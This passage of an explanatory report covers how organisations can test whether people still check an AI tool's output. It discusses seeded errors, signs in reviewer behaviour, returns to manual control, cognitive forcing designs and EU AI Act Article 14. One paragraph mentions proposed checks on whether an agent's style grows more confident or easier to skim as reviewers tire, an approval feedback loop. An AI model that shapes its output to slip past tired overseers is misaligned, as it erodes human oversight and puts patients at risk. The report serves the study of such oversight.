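In the first six months, 93 fakes per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication or for comparing groups. When a score has consequences for the individual, such as compulsory retraining, the researchers recommend at least 0.8 and ideally more than 0.9. Raising the reliability from 0.7 to 0.9 takes about 360 fakes, nearly four times as many. By the last six months it would have taken 728, more than any screener had seen, because most screeners now scored so highly that they were harder to tell apart.

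At this airport's rate of projection, a screener would see 345 fakes in about 12,000 bags. A clinician who handles 600 messages in six months would see 12 seeded errors. The clinic could seed more, but if every tenth draft contained a deliberate error, clinicians would be checking a much worse tool than the one they normally use.

Pooled results can also show when people's attention fades. CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), a newsletter from a Swiss centre for security research, describes a study of projection data in which screeners' detection fell after ten minutes when their workload was high. A clinic could similarly compare results from the first and last hours of the day.

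### Planting errors without harming anyone

An airport screener can safely miss a fake bomb because the bag never contained a real one, but an overdose planted in a draft reply could reach the patient. To prevent this, the clinic would need software that holds the reply when the clinician presses "send", reveals the planted error and presents the original draft for review. If that software failed, the test could injure someone. Planting errors in replies to old or invented messages would be safer, but clinicians may notice an unfamiliar patient and check more carefully than usual.

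The planted errors should also resemble the ones the tool makes. It is probably best to use errors that auditors have already found in real drafts, since invented ones may be too obvious and make the catch rate look better than it is. Even a set of real errors will leave out any kind that no one has caught yet. After a major update, the clinic should add errors from the new version.

Seeded errors take up some of the time clinicians have for corrections. In the earlier example, they could make at most 90 corrections a month. If they spent 20 of those on seeded errors in a month when the tool was already performing poorly, more real errors could get through. To limit the time lost, the software can reveal a seeded error as soon as someone starts to correct it.

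### Signs in reviewers' behaviour

Organisations can also look for indirect signs that people have stopped checking. Mitchell and colleagues list several in their 2026 inventory of ways to support the people who oversee AI agents. These signs are easy to collect because software already logs most of the data, but each can also appear when people are still checking.

| Sign | Worrying explanation | Innocent explanation |
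|---|---|---|
| Review time falls while the approval rate stays the same | People read less carefully | People know the format better, or drafts are shorter |
| Reviewers disagree with the machine less often | People give in to it | The machine makes fewer errors |
| Reviewers stop asking for more information when the stakes rise | People no longer really review | The drafts now include what they need |

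If clinicians' corrections to a tool's output fall from 40 to 20 a month, the tool may be making half as many errors, or the clinicians may be catching half the share they used to. Seeded errors would distinguish the two, because the clinic knows how many it planted and can work out what share clinicians catch.

Review time is more informative when it is too short for the person to have read the work. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs over a minute for a 300-word draft, so a clinician who approves it in ten seconds has at best skimmed it. Mitchell and colleagues also suggest checking whether review time rises with the complexity of the work. A general fall in review time could mean that a clinician has learned to work faster, but a faster clinician should still take longer over a difficult case. A long review is weak evidence that the person caught the errors. In the experiment with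 silent defects, most of the programmers who missed a defect had done some extra checking.

Monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer may later use the data to judge performance instead of supporting oversight. The inventory's measures are also subject to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people treat it as a target. A clinician whose manager tracks review time can leave a draft open without reading it, and one whose manager wants to see more disagreement can change a few words.

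Seeded errors are harder to game, but people can still do it. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their hit rates, which gives screeners a reason to learn what the fakes look like. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that a missed planted error could trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. A break disrupts little work, so one miss may justify it. Retraining needs much better evidence, since even someone who catches 80% of errors will miss one in five.

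Mitchell and colleagues did not test the proposals in their inventory. They present a few as new, including checks on whether an agent's style becomes more confident or easier to skim as its reviewers tire. These checks might reveal the approval feedback loop described earlier. The remedies below have more evidence to support them.

### Brief returns to manual control

In the 1993 experiments on complacency, the task that people monitored for automation failures stayed automated throughout. *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, 1996) tested whether briefly doing the automated task by hand would make people better at monitoring it afterwards. Participants again did three tasks in a flight simulation, with the engine-gauge task automated, over three 30-minute sessions. In the middle of the second session, one group monitored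 the gauges without automation for ten minutes. In a second group, only people who had been detecting too few failures did so. A comparison group kept the automation throughout.

*The Adaptive Function allocation for Intelligent Cockpits (AFAIC) program* (Morrison, 1993) gives an early account of this work, with results for 18 non-pilots. All three groups detected about 35% of the automation's failures in the first 40 minutes. After the ten-minute manual period, the two groups that could return to manual control averaged about 62%, a large gain, though they still missed nearly four failures in ten. Experienced pilots showed a similar pattern from a higher starting point.

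The benefit faded with time, but in a follow-up study, a second manual period half an hour after the first kept detection high. Returning control only to the people who needed it worked about as well as returning it to everyone. That could save effort, but the organisation would need a reliable measure of how well each person catches errors, which is hard to get outside a simulator.

A later experiment found no lasting benefit. Jones (2007), in *Effect Of Repeated Function Allocation And Reliability On Automation Induced Monitoring Inefficiency*, gave undergraduates repeated five-minute periods of manual control, separated by about 20 minutes of automation. They detected more malfunctions during the manual periods but were no better afterwards. Five minutes may be too short, and because the 54 participants were spread over six conditions, a modest benefit could have gone unnoticed.

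Avril, Cegarra and colleagues recorded where people looked during 90 minutes of a similar simulation. When the automation was perfectly reliable, people looked at the automated task less and less, but planned periods of manual control greatly reduced this decline. People can look at a task without detecting its errors, so this supports the 1996 result only indirectly.

In a preliminary analysis in Morrison's collection, performance got worse as the number of switches between manual and automatic control increased. The loss was smaller when people rather than the computer decided when to switch. No one seems to have established the best interval between switches, and it probably differs between jobs.

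It is also unclear how to apply these results to a drafting tool. Monitoring gauges by hand exercises the same skill as spotting what the automation has missed, but writing a reply takes a different skill from checking one. Turning off the highlighting of urgent messages for an hour would be closer to monitoring gauges by hand, because clinicians would have to find all the urgent messages themselves.

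### Regular work without the machine

Longer periods of unaided work are meant to preserve the skill that checking depends on. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the task without AI, or rotate between aided and unaided work. There is less evidence for this than for brief returns to manual work. The colonoscopy studies' results conflict on whether doctors lose skill, and none tested whether scheduled practice prevents the loss.

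The case for unaided work as a test is stronger. If clinicians wrote a random tenth of their replies without a draft, and a colleague marked those replies blind, the clinic could see whether their unaided answers were getting worse. Clinicians in the Dutch trial already started 42% of their replies from a blank page, but those replies are a poorer test because the clinicians chose which ones, and probably picked messages they found easy to answer or that the tool handled badly.

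If a draft saves two minutes, writing 100 of the 1,000 replies by hand would take the clinic a little over three extra hours a month. Those replies might also be less accurate, if the drafts help clinicians remember things they would otherwise forget. For a task where the machine clearly prevents serious harm, practice on old cases would be safer than switching the machine off for current patients.

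### Deciding before seeing the advice

*Cognitive forcing* designs interrupt the automatic acceptance of advice, for example by making people commit to an answer before they see the machine's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) tested three such designs online with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI gave advice and was wrong on a quarter of the questions.

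In the forcing designs, people either answered first and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for the advice, or had to click to see it. In the ordinary designs, the advice and an explanation appeared immediately. The table shows how well people picked the ingredient.

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI wrong: followed it | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI wrong: picked the right ingredient | 49% | 8% | 27% |
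| All questions: picked the right ingredient | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing reduced the share of people who followed it by 16 percentage points (*d* = 0.36, where *d* is the difference in standard deviations) and more than tripled the share who were right (*d* = 0.66). But people with no AI did much better still on those questions, and forcing hardly changed the overall score. When the AI was correct, judging from the averages, people were right about 72% of the time with ordinary advice and about 67% with forcing, so forcing seems to have discouraged some good reliance along with the bad. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the study does not show that answering first is better than simply waiting.

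In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) tested the effect of having professionals commit to a provisional diagnosis before seeing an AI's conclusions. Nineteen veterinary radiologists examined 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's conclusions from the start, while eight recorded their own diagnosis first. When the AI flagged a finding, the radiologists who committed first agreed with it 65% of the time, compared with 71% for the others.

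They also agreed with the AI less when it was right. On the findings with the most dependable reference answers, committing first raised accuracy from 62% to 66% when the AI was wrong but lowered it from 96% to 94% when the AI was right. If we take these small differences at face value, committing first improves overall accuracy only when the AI is wrong on more than a third of findings. A hospital might still prefer it if missing the AI's errors did far more harm than rejecting its correct advice.

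The radiologists revised only 70 of 10,560 provisional judgements, or about 5% of those that conflicted with the AI, even though the AI was more accurate than they were. Committing first may therefore have made them stick to their own first answer instead of the machine's. Committing first did not detectably lengthen the task, which averaged about 190 seconds per X-ray in both groups, but those who did so rated the AI as less useful.

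Results elsewhere are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study of 373 people in which three forcing designs did not reduce bias from AI advice about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. *Who Does What?* (2026) notes that some researchers have found forcing can worsen automation bias. The benefit may also depend on personality. In the experiment with meals, forcing clearly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, but its effect on others was small and not statistically significant.

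Users' dislike of friction is another obstacle. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that in earlier research, people often found the most effective designs frustrating or cumbersome. In *To Trust or to Think*, the dislike was fairly mild. People rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale) but did not significantly prefer the ordinary ones. However, people who liked a design more tended to do worse with it when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its interface by user satisfaction could easily pick the one with which users miss the most errors.

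People may prefer an easier check to a compulsory pause. *AI Watchdog* also cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out unaided. A draft that linked each dose to the relevant line of the patient's record might meet that condition.

Clinicians at the clinic could commit first by typing a few words, such as "wait four weeks", before the draft appears. At 20 seconds a message, this would take about five and a half hours a month for all 1,000 messages, or just over two hours for the 400 about medicines. The clinic would then have a record of their first answers and could count how often a wrong draft changed a right answer, which it cannot tell from the drafts and final replies alone.

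### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will require that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. Providers will have to build these systems so that overseers can monitor them for anomalies, interpret their output, and override or stop them. Providers will also have to enable overseers to remain aware of automation bias, which the Act describes as a possible tendency to rely or over-rely on the output automatically.

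These duties do not apply yet. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation that postponed them came into force on 27 July 2026. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment or education, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). A tool that only drafts replies to patients may not count as high-risk, depending on what it does and how regulators classify it.

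Article 14 sets no minimum for the share of errors a person must catch. Knowing about automation bias is also a weak safeguard by itself, as the pilots who shut down a healthy engine showed.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) propose judging oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They warn that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, where people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do so. Suppose two clinics each name a clinician to oversee a tool that gets 50 of 1,000 drafts wrong. One clinician catches 40 of the errors and the other catches 10. Records of the appointments would not show this difference, but testing each clinician with 20 deliberately planted errors would almost certainly reveal it.
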